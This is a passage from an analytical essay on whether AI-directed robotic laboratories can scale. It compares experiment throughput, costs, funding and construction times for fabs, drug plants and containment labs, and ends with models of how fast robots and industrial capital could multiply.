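The final tests were manual too. The team retested the most promising recipes in ordinary tubes because the robots' plates let in less oxygen. The best recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per liter in tubes but only 0.29 in plates. Of the six best recipes, the one that did best in plates came fifth in tubes. Six recipes are too few to measure how well plate results predicted tube results, but if the plates were a poor guide, finding a better plate would have helped more than testing more recipes on the existing ones.

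GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyze each round of experiments and design the next, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. With 20 hours for the reactions in each round, six rounds could in principle take less than a week, but they took six months. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build more laboratories, because more robots would have shortened the time spent working through as many as 146 plates in a round, though not the time people spent fixing the ingredients. The team was also getting faster, and completed the last three rounds in only two months.

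### Why a high count can mislead

The drug company Recursion can run far more experiments than either of these laboratories, up to 2.2 million a week in Salt Lake City. In each experiment, robots treat and photograph the cells in one well of a 1,536-well plate. Recursion has taken several drug candidates into clinical trials, but at full capacity it could run more than 100 million experiments a year, so very few of them lead directly to a drug.

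At the other extreme, *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a chemistry laboratory run by AI agents, where each experiment takes nearly an hour. An agent planning a 10.8-hour overnight run estimated that 10 to 13 experiments would fit if nothing went wrong. It expected 8 to 10 valid results after allowing for failed measurements, or 5 to 8 on a bad night.

| Laboratory | Experiments per day | Share of time running | Useful results per experiment |
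|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, 17-day run | 21 recipes | Furnaces perhaps two-thirds full | 1 target material per 10 recipes |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5 | About 200 recipes | Not reported | 6 finalists from 36,000 recipes |
| Recursion | Up to 314,000 wells | Not reported | Not reported |
| La Agente Óptima | 10 to 13 a night at best | Not reported | 8 to 10 valid results expected a night |

An experiment means something different in each row of the table, so the figures don't show that Recursion's laboratory is 15,000 times as productive as the A-Lab. Even within one project, the count depends on the unit. The GPT-5 project can be counted as six rounds, 580 plates, 36,000 recipes or nearly 150,000 measurements. A useful result is just as hard to define, because the software can still learn from a failed recipe.

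Robotic laboratories can run many experiments mainly because every experiment follows the same steps. In the GPT-5 project, the robots always dispensed, warmed and measured, and only the amounts of the ingredients changed. *Infrastructure First* (2026), which argues for building such laboratories in poorer countries, cites one system that can make 6,048 thin films a day, while a chemist making organic molecules by hand rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day. But the films and the molecules involve different work, so the ratio of the two numbers is a poor guide to what a robot chemist could do.

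The A-Lab is narrow in a different way. Its operators started with 432 candidate materials and removed those that would react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose 57 whose ingredients they could easily get. They had already excluded sulfides, which are awkward to handle, and anything containing very rare or toxic elements. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab definitely failed to make, 11 had reactions that were too slow. Chemists often solve this by grinding the sample again and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's software couldn't order that. When the team did it by hand, they made two more of the targets.

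Running many experiments with one protocol is weak evidence of laboratory capacity in general. Ginkgo's liquid-handling robots could fill thousands of wells a day and still be unable to fire a ceramic pellet, and the A-Lab can't grow cells. Coley doubts that today's push-button systems can make the new molecules society most needs, partly because real laboratories have to handle sticky powders and thick liquids.

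Ginkgo is trying to make its laboratories more flexible by putting each instrument on a cart with its own robotic arm, so that staff can rearrange the carts for a new kind of experiment. At a conference in February 2026, it invited visitors to type in experiments in ordinary language, and by the afternoon the laboratory was running dozens of them at once. That is better evidence of general capacity than the number of wells filled, though the system still handles only work that fits in standard plates. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, compares the company's progress to that of Waymo's self-driving cars five years ago.

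### Measuring whether more robots give more results

The proposal to build past the bottleneck assumes that ten times as many robots would produce something like ten times as many results. A simple way to check is to measure

E = R(N) ÷ (N × R(1))

where R(1) is the number of useful results per month from one set of equipment, and R(N) is the number from N sets working on the same kind of problem. If E is 1, ten sets produce ten times as much. If it is 0.5, they produce five times as much.

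*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a similar measure for AI agents that run experiments on computers. One agent completed 2.26 trials an hour and ten specialized agents together completed 18.15, so E was 0.80. However, this counts trials rather than useful results, and computer experiments avoid physical problems such as spills and powder shortages.

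The published results from the A-Lab and Ginkgo each describe a laboratory of one size, so they can't show how output changes with size. Researchers at Berkeley could find out by running similar lists of targets with four furnaces and then with eight, and recording how many materials were made and how many hours people worked each time. If those hours rose in proportion to the number of furnaces, the supply of trained people would still limit how many laboratories anyone could run.

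The Innovative Genomics Institute, a gene-editing research center in California, gives a rare public figure for staffing. Its $1 million automated system, which isolates microbes from the guts of cattle, needs one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The labor this saves is hard to estimate without knowing how many microbes two people could isolate by hand.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting throughput also state how long each batch took, how many devices ran in parallel, and how much failures and retries cost. It also suggests causing faults on purpose, such as moving a container or cutting off communications, to see whether the laboratory can recover. Another proposed test is to replace a device with one from a different supplier. This matters for a large buildout, which may need more identical machines than any one supplier can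 provide.

It would also help to measure the benefit of faster robots separately from the benefit of choosing better experiments. Adesiji and colleagues describe the enhancement factor, which compares the quality of two methods' results after the same number of experiments. If a laboratory with twice as many robots finds better materials only because it tests twice as many recipes, its enhancement factor will stay the same. That improvement in materials would be a point in favor of building more laboratories and robots.

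Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is connecting its automated instruments, supercomputers and AI models through a program called INTERSECT. Its public description explains how the parts fit together but gives no figure for how many experiments they run in a given time. This omission is common. Until more laboratories publish their number of valid results per month, hours of downtime and hours of human work, outsiders will have to rely on counts of wells and samples.

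### What one experiment costs

Smith and colleagues write that materials account for most of the cost of an experiment in autonomous laboratories, and staff for a smaller part. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Kelly says automation shifts research spending from 95 percent overhead to 90 percent reagents, which would give ten times as much data per dollar.

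The GPT-5 project allows a rough check. The ingredients of the Stanford recipe cost $1,676 per liter, and each recipe needs four reactions of 20 microliters, which use about 13 cents' worth. The ingredients for all 36,000 recipes would therefore cost only about $4,800. Ginkgo hasn't published the other costs, so the table uses estimates for a small team and a moderate amount of equipment.

| Cost | Basis | Per recipe |
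|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Four 20-microliter reactions at $1,676 per liter | $0.13 |
| Staff (assumed) | Five people for six months at $200,000 a year each | $14 |
| Equipment (assumed) | $5 million of machines that last five years, used only for this project | $14 |
| Total | | About $28 |

On these assumptions the project cost about $1 million, or $170,000 for each of the six finalists. Ingredients made up less than 1 percent of the total. If the same people and machines had tested ten times as many recipes, the cost per recipe would have fallen to about $3, and ingredients would still have made up less than 5 percent of it.

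The estimate leaves out plastic plates and pipette tips, which could easily cost more than the ingredients. Kelly's figure is also more plausible for experiments that use expensive materials. One commercial kit for making proteins this way has a list price of $800,000 per gram of protein, although kit prices aren't directly comparable with the cost of ingredients. But for cheap reactions like these, the main way to lower the cost is to keep the machines busy, for example by renting them out. In March 2026, Ginkgo began selling time on its robots to outside researchers, starting at $39 a run.

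### Who is paying for more laboratories

Investors have become much more interested in automated laboratories since 2025. Periodic Labs, a startup in Menlo Park, California, raised $300 million in its first funding round in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). It is building laboratories where AI systems can test new materials made from powders, and one of its goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, the company calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for science.

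Lila Sciences, founded in 2023, had raised $550 million by October 2025 for what it calls AI Science Factories, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* describes its plans for new sites in Boston, San Francisco and London. Yet Lila's chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". He thinks brute force might produce a slightly better drug, but that the next breakthrough will come from better reasoning. His view is close to Amodei's.

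Governments have spent comparable amounts. *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), an essay from the American think tank IFP, reports over $500 million in public and private funding in Canada. In the United States, it lists a $100 million program for semiconductor materials and a $40 million program for catalysts.

| Funding | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | $550 million | Total to October 2025 |
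| Canada, public and private | Over $500 million | Total to August 2025 |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | First round, September 2025 |
| US semiconductor materials program | $100 million | Announced by August 2025 |
| US catalyst program | $40 million | Announced by August 2025 |
| Capital spending of five US technology firms | $381 billion | 2025 alone |

The last row comes from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, much of it on data centers. The laboratory funding in the table comes to about $1.5 billion. The five firms spent that much every day and a half in 2025. The laboratory total leaves out drug companies and Ginkgo itself, but it also includes money for salaries and computing, so only part of it went to the laboratories themselves.

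The gap may narrow. In June 2026 Lila was in talks to raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). Forbes reported in May that Periodic was raising at least $500 million, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science*. But in late September a company profile by Maini, an editor at Contrary Research, listed only the original $300 million and 64 employees. Even if both companies raised all the money they sought, the total would be about $4 billion. Wachter and Wachter put the five technology firms' forecast spending for 2026 at $755 billion, or about $4 billion every two days.

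American public spending is growing through the Genesis Mission, a federal program that connects AI models with automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. In October 2026 the Department of Energy chose SLAC, a national laboratory, to lead a Genesis project on autonomous research into catalysts (SLAC, 2026). The program had nearly 300 projects by November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, though many involve only computing. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which is ambitious for a government program but far short of the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

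One of the larger public purchases is a $47 million Ginkgo system for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, where Ginkgo is also due to have a 97-robot laboratory running by 2030. One percent of the five technology firms' 2026 capital spending would pay for about 160 systems at that price. So if those firms decided that experiments were holding them back, they could afford a large expansion, but they would still have to wait for someone to build the laboratories.

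## How long factories, drug plants and research facilities take to build

Nobody has yet built hundreds of robotic laboratories, so any estimate of how long that would take has to be based on how long similar buildings took. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. Chip factories, drug plants and high-security laboratories are reasonable choices because they too are full of precise equipment that must work reliably before the building is useful.

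Published building times are easy to misread because they cover different periods. Some start at the first permit application and others at groundbreaking, and some end when construction is finished.

| Project | Count starts | Count stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 635 chip factories, 1990–2020 | Construction begins | Production begins | 22 months on average |
| US chip factories, 2010s | Construction begins | Production begins | 30 months on average |
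| US chip factories, 2025 estimate | Permits and design | First wafers | 38 months |
| Taiwanese chip factories, 2025 estimate | Permits and design | Builder hands over the plant | 19 months |
| TSMC's second Arizona factory | Construction begins | Volume production (planned) | 55 to 60 months |
| Montreal vaccine plant | Design and construction begin | License | 24 months |
| Moderna's plant in Laval, Quebec | Announcement | First doses | 41 months |
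| Marburg vaccine plant (conversion) | Purchase announced | Regulator's approval | 6 months |
| Boston high-containment laboratory | Construction begins | Approval for the most dangerous pathogens | 12 years |
| Kansas animal-disease laboratory | Groundbreaking | Registration for dangerous pathogens (planned) | 12 years |
| NSLS-II X-ray source, New York | Groundbreaking | First X-rays | 5 years |
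| Tesla's Shanghai factory | Groundbreaking | Trial production | 8 months |
| xAI's Memphis data center (conversion) | Work begins | Computers running | 4 months |

### Chip factories

The largest dataset is in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), which covers 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. Japan was the fastest region at 584 days, while the Americas averaged 736. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

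The American figure for the 2010s may be too low. VerWey counted only factories that had started production by December 2020, so a plant that broke ground in 2018 and took four years isn't in the data. But companies built only 22 American plants in that decade, and a few very slow ones could account for much of the rise.

Size doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries. China's 32 largest plants took an average of 655 days to build, less than the 701 days for all its plants. Experience may matter more. China built 14 new plants in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. American companies built fewer plants each decade and got slower. If experience is the reason, a large program of laboratory building would speed up over time, which would support the "build more" view.

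Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, reports a wider gap between Taiwan and the United States, but its figures for the two countries cover different periods. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan, ending when the builder hands over the plant. Its executive Herbert Blaschitz put the American figure at 38 months, twice as long, according to TechSpot, but that count continues until the first wafers. VerWey's figures use the same start and end points everywhere, and they show that American plants of the 2010s took 43 percent longer than Taiwan's.

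TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, planned to start full production at its first Arizona factory in 2024, then moved the target to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment (Fortune, *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan*, 2024). The factory reached volume production in late 2024 after all.

The second factory shows more clearly how the time divides up. TSMC (2022) announced in December 2022 that construction had begun, with production due in 2026. Workers raised the last steel beam about 14 months later, in February 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that they finished the structure in 2025 and that equipment was due to start moving in during the last quarter of 2026. TSMC now expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*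 (2026). That would be about three and a half years after the last beam went up. Some of that wait may be deliberate, since a company has little reason to fill a factory with expensive machines before its customers want the output.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on December 4, 2026, and gave no production date.

### Drug plants and the work that follows construction

The White House's *Executive Order 14293* (May 2025) cites industry estimates that new drug manufacturing capacity may take "as long as 5 to 10 years" to build, but doesn't specify when that period starts or ends. Companies that want lighter regulation have some reason to quote long times. Still, an executive at the medical supplier B. Braun gave a similar range of five to seven years at a public meeting.

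Much of the time is spent after the builders have finished. First the owner commissions the plant, which means checking that the air, water, power and machines all work. The owner then qualifies the plant by showing that each room and machine is suited to its purpose. Next the company does engineering runs, which are full-scale rehearsals of production, and makes a series of batches that must all come out the same. Government inspectors also visit, and the regulator decides whether the company may sell what it makes.

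Even a vaccine plant built in a hurry can take most of a year. Canada's National Research Council, a government agency, started design and construction of one in Montreal in August 2020, during the pandemic. The outer shell was up by December, and the building was complete the following June, after ten months. Such plants generally take two years or more, according to the council's *Biologics Manufacturing Centre Milestones* (2021).

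The council planned to apply for a license that August. It received one in August 2022, after preparing more than 50 rooms and 250 pieces of equipment for inspection (National Research Council of Canada, *Biologics Manufacturing Centre*). Part of the delay came from a shortage of materials, most of which the council secured only in January 2022 (National Research Council of Canada, *How do you build a new facility and start using it*). After ten months of building, the plant therefore needed 14 months of other work before it was licensed. It never made the Novavax vaccine the government had chosen for it, and its operator canceled the contract in March 2025 (Laxer, 2025).

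Moderna's plant in nearby Laval followed a similar timeline, though it was not an emergency project. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Moderna mRNA Vaccine Facility, Quebec* dates the announcement to April 2022, the end of construction to February 2024 and the first doses to September 2025. Construction therefore ended 22 months after the announcement, and the first doses came 19 months later.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually first visits a new plant when a company applies to sell something made there. By then a fault in the layout can be very expensive to fix. Under the agency's PreCheck pilot, which started in February 2026, companies send the FDA details of a plant before it opens and get advice on them. Later they can meet the agency about their product application, and inspectors may come sooner. The FDA chose seven plants from more than 80 requests, and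 work with them was due to begin in July. The agency doesn't promise faster approvals, and it is too early to tell whether the advice helps.

### High-containment laboratories and large instruments

Research buildings don't need a license to sell drugs, but those that handle dangerous pathogens face stricter checks than most factories. Biosafety levels range from 1, for nearly harmless microbes, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola.

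Boston University won federal funding for a biosafety level 4 laboratory in September 2003. It received its last building approval in February 2006 and planned to finish in the summer of 2008, according to *BU Gets Federal Approval for 194,000-SF High Security Lab* (2006). Construction went roughly to plan. Neighbors then fought the laboratory in public and in court, and it couldn't start even level 2 work until March 2012, as When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built* recounts. The city gave final approval for level 4 work in December 2017, BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017) reported. The building had already stood for nine years, so faster construction would have made almost no difference.

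The Department of Homeland Security chose a site in Kansas for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in 2009, completed the design in 2012, began building the laboratory in 2015 and reported it finished in May 2022, at a cost of $1.25 billion. The Department of Agriculture, which was to run the facility, hired outside reviewers to check the commissioning. *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026), by the USDA Office of Inspector General, reports that the reviewers found five failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items.

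Some of the problems were physical, including poor room seals and animal pens that staff couldn't clean with the animals inside. The department had to restart commissioning. It expects permission for level 3 work with dangerous pathogens in spring 2027 and has no date for level 4. But work began at level 1 in June 2023 and at level 2 in February 2024, so a laboratory for ordinary biology could avoid most of the delay.

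Large instruments are slow to build for other reasons. A synchrotron is a ring, often hundreds of meters around, in which fast electrons produce very bright X-rays for studying materials and proteins. The US Department of Energy approved the need for a new one, NSLS-II, in 2005. Brookhaven National Laboratory broke ground in 2009 and produced the first X-rays in 2014. Few organizations have built a synchrotron, so builders have less chance to get faster through practice.

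### Factories finished in months

Tesla started trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after groundbreaking. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) use that factory as a guide to how fast robot factories could be built. They think a new one in China could take six to nine months if demand were enormous and money were not a constraint, compared with 10 to 12 months normally. In most Western countries they expect two years or more. Their estimates assume that humans manage and build the factories, so they leave out any speedup from AI or robots.

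AI companies have moved even faster. Elon Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it had its Colossus data center in Memphis running 122 days after starting work. The company used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines to supply power.

These cases are famous because they were fast, whereas VerWey's 635 factories include ordinary and slow ones. Tesla also had a head start because it was already making the same car in California. Trial production is also an early point at which to stop counting build time. By that standard, the Montreal plant would have counted as open well before it had its license.

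How closely a laboratory could match Tesla's speed depends on the kind of laboratory. The A-Lab took over a year to assemble, but someone copying it would already have the drawings, the parts list and the software. The Shanghai factory is a fair comparison for the fiftieth copy of a laboratory that bakes ceramics, provided the equipment is available. A data center is a weaker comparison because it consists mostly of identical racks of computers, while a laboratory needs many kinds of machines that can pass samples to one another. The laboratories in Boston and Kansas are the best comparisons for a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses.

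Copies of a facility may still be slow to build if too many people want them at once. TSMC had trouble finding installers for just one site, and Exyte warns that chipmakers in the West are competing for the same construction workers.

### What could shorten each phase

AI planning, robot crews and looser rules would each speed up different parts of a project. The table uses the example of a new building for the battery laboratory in the United States. Its durations are assumptions, chosen to give a total a little below Exyte's figure for American chip factories.

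| Phase | AI planning | Round-the-clock robot crews | Looser rules | Months, now and faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Large saving, especially with a reused design | None | Some, through fewer reviews | 6 → 2 |
| Permits | Some, through better applications | None | Large saving | 6 → 1 |
| Building | Some, through better scheduling | Large saving | Little | 12 → 5 |
| Equipment delivery | Some, through earlier orders | None, unless robots also make the equipment | Little | 12 → 12 |
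| Installation | Some | Large saving | Little | 4 → 2 |
| Qualification | Some, through complete records | Some, through testing at night | Large for drugs, small for a battery laboratory | 6 → 4 |

At the ordinary pace, the laboratory opens in month 34. The team orders the equipment in month 6, when the design is ready, and the equipment arrives in month 18, while the building is still going up. With every phase sped up, the building is ready in month 8, but the equipment doesn't arrive until month 14, so the laboratory opens in month 20. If the equipment had arrived by month 8, the laboratory would have opened in month 14.

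*Design.* Blaschitz says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the builders do the same work every day and don't need the detail. AI that advised workers on site might give less experienced crews some of that knowledge. Exyte also sells "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a computer model of the plant before anyone builds it. Its main reported benefit is saving energy, and Exyte has a commercial interest in recommending it. But an AI planner would have helped the Kansas laboratory if it had caught the badly designed animal pens before construction.

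*Permits.* Full environmental reviews under American federal law averaged four and a half years for 1,276 projects between 2010 and 2018, according to VerWey. Most private laboratories wouldn't need one, because the reviews apply only to major federal actions. Clean-air permits can take 12 to 18 months for some large plants. AI can write an application overnight, but it can't speed up an agency's review or settle a neighbor's lawsuit. Changing the rules can save a lot of time. Regulators gave Intel's factory in Oregon a permit that approved equipment and process changes in advance, as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. Intel made 150 to 200 such changes without asking again, which saved hundreds of working days.

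Blaschitz estimates that a large chip factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. If 7,000 people worked 50 hours a week, 35 million hours would take them 100 weeks. The same number of robots, working at the same speed around the clock, would take about 30 weeks. The real saving would be smaller, because concrete takes time to harden, crews get in one another's way and many large sites already run more than one shift. Robots that can do the work of a whole building crew also don't exist yet. But human workers built the Montreal plant in ten months, so some of the saving is already available to anyone willing to spend the money.

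*Equipment delivery and installation.* Equipment makes up over 80 percent of the cost of a chip factory, and whether suppliers could keep up with a boom is a large, separate question. Installing the equipment is mostly skilled manual work. A big chip factory has about 2,000 machines, and each needs around 50 connections, such as power, gas and water. Many crews can work at once, so workers guided by AI could help well before capable robots are available.

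AI could keep accurate qualification records, which might have avoided part of the Kansas laboratory's second commissioning. The tests are harder to shorten, because a trial run of vaccine production takes as long as actual production. Qualifying a battery laboratory is easier because no regulator has to approve its pellets, but its owners still need to check that the robots weigh powders correctly and that two furnaces set to the same temperature give the same result. Without those checks, the laboratory would open earlier but its data would be untrustworthy.

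### Converting existing buildings

A company can avoid much of this time by moving into an existing building. In September 2020 the German company BioNTech announced that it was buying a drug plant in Marburg from Novartis. The plant came with suitable equipment and 300 experienced staff, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020). BioNTech (2021) reported that European regulators approved vaccine production there on March 26, 2021, about six months after the announcement.

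Few conversions will go that well, because the staff at this site already knew how to run a drug plant and regulators had a strong reason to hurry during a pandemic. In a more ordinary conversion at the same site, Novartis began refitting part of the plant to make antibodies in 2016 and started commercial production in 2018, according to a company history from BioNTech.

Estimates from the American drug industry fall in a similar range. BioSpace's *Drugmakers Push FDA To Extend Support to Existing Facilities* quotes Kevin Webb of the API Innovation Center, who says a company can switch a production line to a new drug in one to two years for a couple of million dollars. He says a new plant takes ten years and at least $700 million. Webb was arguing for more support for existing plants, and his ten-year estimate for new ones is at the top of the official range. Denain and Rivière estimate that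 refitting an American car assembly plant takes six to ten months.

Converting an existing building shortens construction and may simplify permits, but the new equipment still has to arrive and pass its tests. According to the executive order, changing an existing production line also requires extensive approval, and PreCheck is open only to new plants. The building itself may also be unsuitable. A sensitive microscope needs a floor that doesn't shake, and a warehouse may lack the ventilation for toxic powders or the power supply for dozens of furnaces.

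The supply of suitable buildings is limited too. A 2022 survey covered 37 plants that together had nearly a quarter of American capacity for making generic drugs. Thirty percent of them were using less than half their capacity, and almost 60 percent of the unused capacity could have been running within a year. That would help with early expansion but would not supply a tenfold increase, and the best buildings would be taken first.

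Singapore's government prepares industrial estates with roads and power before any company has signed up, and some include finished buildings with chilled water, gas supplies and protection against vibration. A government that expected a boom in laboratories could do the same, at the risk of leaving buildings empty. At the ordinary pace in the table above, a team that moved into such a building and ordered its equipment on the first day would open in month 22 instead of month 34. It would spend more than half of those 22 months waiting for the equipment.

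## How fast robots and industrial capital could multiply

Once AI and robots have shortened the other phases, the battery laboratory's opening date depends on when its equipment arrives. Equipment makers could deliver sooner if they had more factories and machines, but the companies that supply those have the same problem. The speed of a large buildout therefore depends on how quickly industry as a whole can produce more factories and machines. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates this rate in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). In the first part, he finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's production methods.

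### The maximum growth rate

A hypothetical economy has two industries, one that builds factories and one that makes robots. Every factory needs 10 robots to run it. In a year, a staffed factory can either build one new factory or make 20 robots.

Suppose the economy has three staffed factories. If two of them build factories and the third makes robots, a year's work yields two new factories and the 20 robots needed to staff them, so the economy grows by two thirds a year. If new factories start work as soon as they are finished, the economy doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.67 years, or just over a year. Any other split is slower. For example, if two factories made robots and one built factories, they would produce 40 robots but add only one staffed factory.

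Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries. Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion data show how much equipment and building space each one uses. On the fastest path, the following holds for every good:

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out equipment + g × amount installed as equipment

The maximum growth rate is the largest g that satisfies this condition for all industries at once, with nothing left over for people to consume. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker and that no other technology improves.

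In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to about 20 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output.

The method has a good record on smaller questions. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But that projection covered an economy much like the one in the tables, while Binder is extrapolating to one with 16 times the share of machinery and no workers.

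### From the maximum to a more realistic rate

Binder first assumes that labor is free, then adds costs one at a time. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times in months. Each column assumes a different number of factory operating hours per week.

| Costs included so far | Today's hours | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
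| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. It would then double every 9 months to 1.2 years if it reinvested all its output, or every 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consumed part of that output.

*Robots and computing* make little difference because they would be cheap compared with the workers they replace. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy running around the clock would double in about 18 months, before the later corrections.

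The energy correction looks too small. Binder doubles the amount of equipment needed for mining and drilling, partly to represent a switch away from fossil fuels, and this adds about a month to the doubling time. But in a separate calculation for an economy running on solar panels and batteries, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18, before counting construction delays. Even that figure assumes four-hour batteries, which couldn't run a factory through the night. In the later summary, Binder says that at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Continuing to burn them would damage the climate, and cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold.

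Binder assumes average *delays* of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction, some of them just before the building opens. A six-month delay therefore means a building takes a year to construct, which is slower than Tesla's Shanghai factory but much faster than an American chip plant.

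The *consumption* row comes from a standard economic model in which people give up some consumption now to have more later. People in the model still save far more than people do today. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out. Binder argues that competition would push saving up, since after two years a country that reinvested everything would have twice the output of a rival that started out equal but reinvested half.

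### Shifting today's economy toward heavy industry

All of these figures describe an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Suppose instead that the toy economy has 30 staffed factories, but 27 of them make shoes and have to keep making them. The other three multiply as before. The total takes 3.6 years to reach 60 factories, because most of the original ones contribute nothing to growth. It then takes only another 1.6 years to reach 120.

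In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this shift for the American economy, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption from falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, and Binder uses them as a rough measure of the whole economy. If factories run around the clock and new equipment takes half a year to enter use, utility output doubles in about four years and again two years later.

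The doubling time depends on how much people save. If they save 30 percent of output and new equipment takes a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years and the first two together take more than ten. Scrapping offices and shops for their materials would shorten this by at most a few months, because most existing buildings are in use or, like houses, contain little that a factory needs.

In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year after AI becomes able to do every job, and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The model assumes a central planner who directs investment toward growth from the first day. Real investors would take longer to be convinced. But the economy may already be partly automated by then, which would shorten the transition.

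### Better methods and faster power

The first two parts of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that factories keep using today's methods, which suit expensive workers and investors who expect a return of about 5 percent a year. In Part 3, Binder considers what would happen if companies chose methods to suit cheap robots, without inventing anything new. They could do without offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs. They could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan is of little use in an economy that grows a billionfold over that time. They could also return to older methods, such as those of 1947 steel mills, which used more workers and less equipment per ton of steel than today's mills. That would be an advantage if robots did the work. Binder's central estimate is that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

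Some of the inputs are weak. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, but these estimates aren't based on measurements.

Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. For a single industry, Binder gives the formula

g = a × e^(−g × delay)

where a is the growth rate without any delay. In the toy economy, a six-month wait for each new factory and its robots lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to 16. If factories were twice as productive, the same wait would lengthen it from about 6 months to 10. The building times in the previous section would therefore be a bigger obstacle to a fast industrial explosion than to a slow one.

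In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a solar power study that Epoch AI singled out as an example of how to analyze a technology, Binder designs a system of thin plastic solar panels that last only a year, with cables and batteries. A system 1,000 kilometers from its users would generate the energy needed to make another like it in about ten days. Allowing for delays and for the factories that make the parts, the power system could double in ten days to a month.

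That limit applies only to energy. In the model with today's methods and fossil fuels, making energy free only cuts the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could limit growth more than energy or metals, since they need longer supply chains, and says they are harder to analyze from first principles.

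### A billion robots a year

Davidson and Hadshar's initial doubling time for robots, about a year, is close to Binder's result. Their tenfold gain from AI-directed workers suggests a similar pace. If factories added robots ten times as fast as they do now, the world's stock would double in about seven months instead of six years, ignoring robots that wear out. Davidson and Hadshar also suggest, by comparison with living things, that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note thought even this was too slow, arguing that there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible rate.

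Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how many robots the world could make by converting car factories. These factories make about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the factories produced half the cars' total weight in robots, they could make nearly a billion a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, citing the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War. If companies had to build new factories instead, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years, even if output doubled annually. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make either route two to ten times faster.

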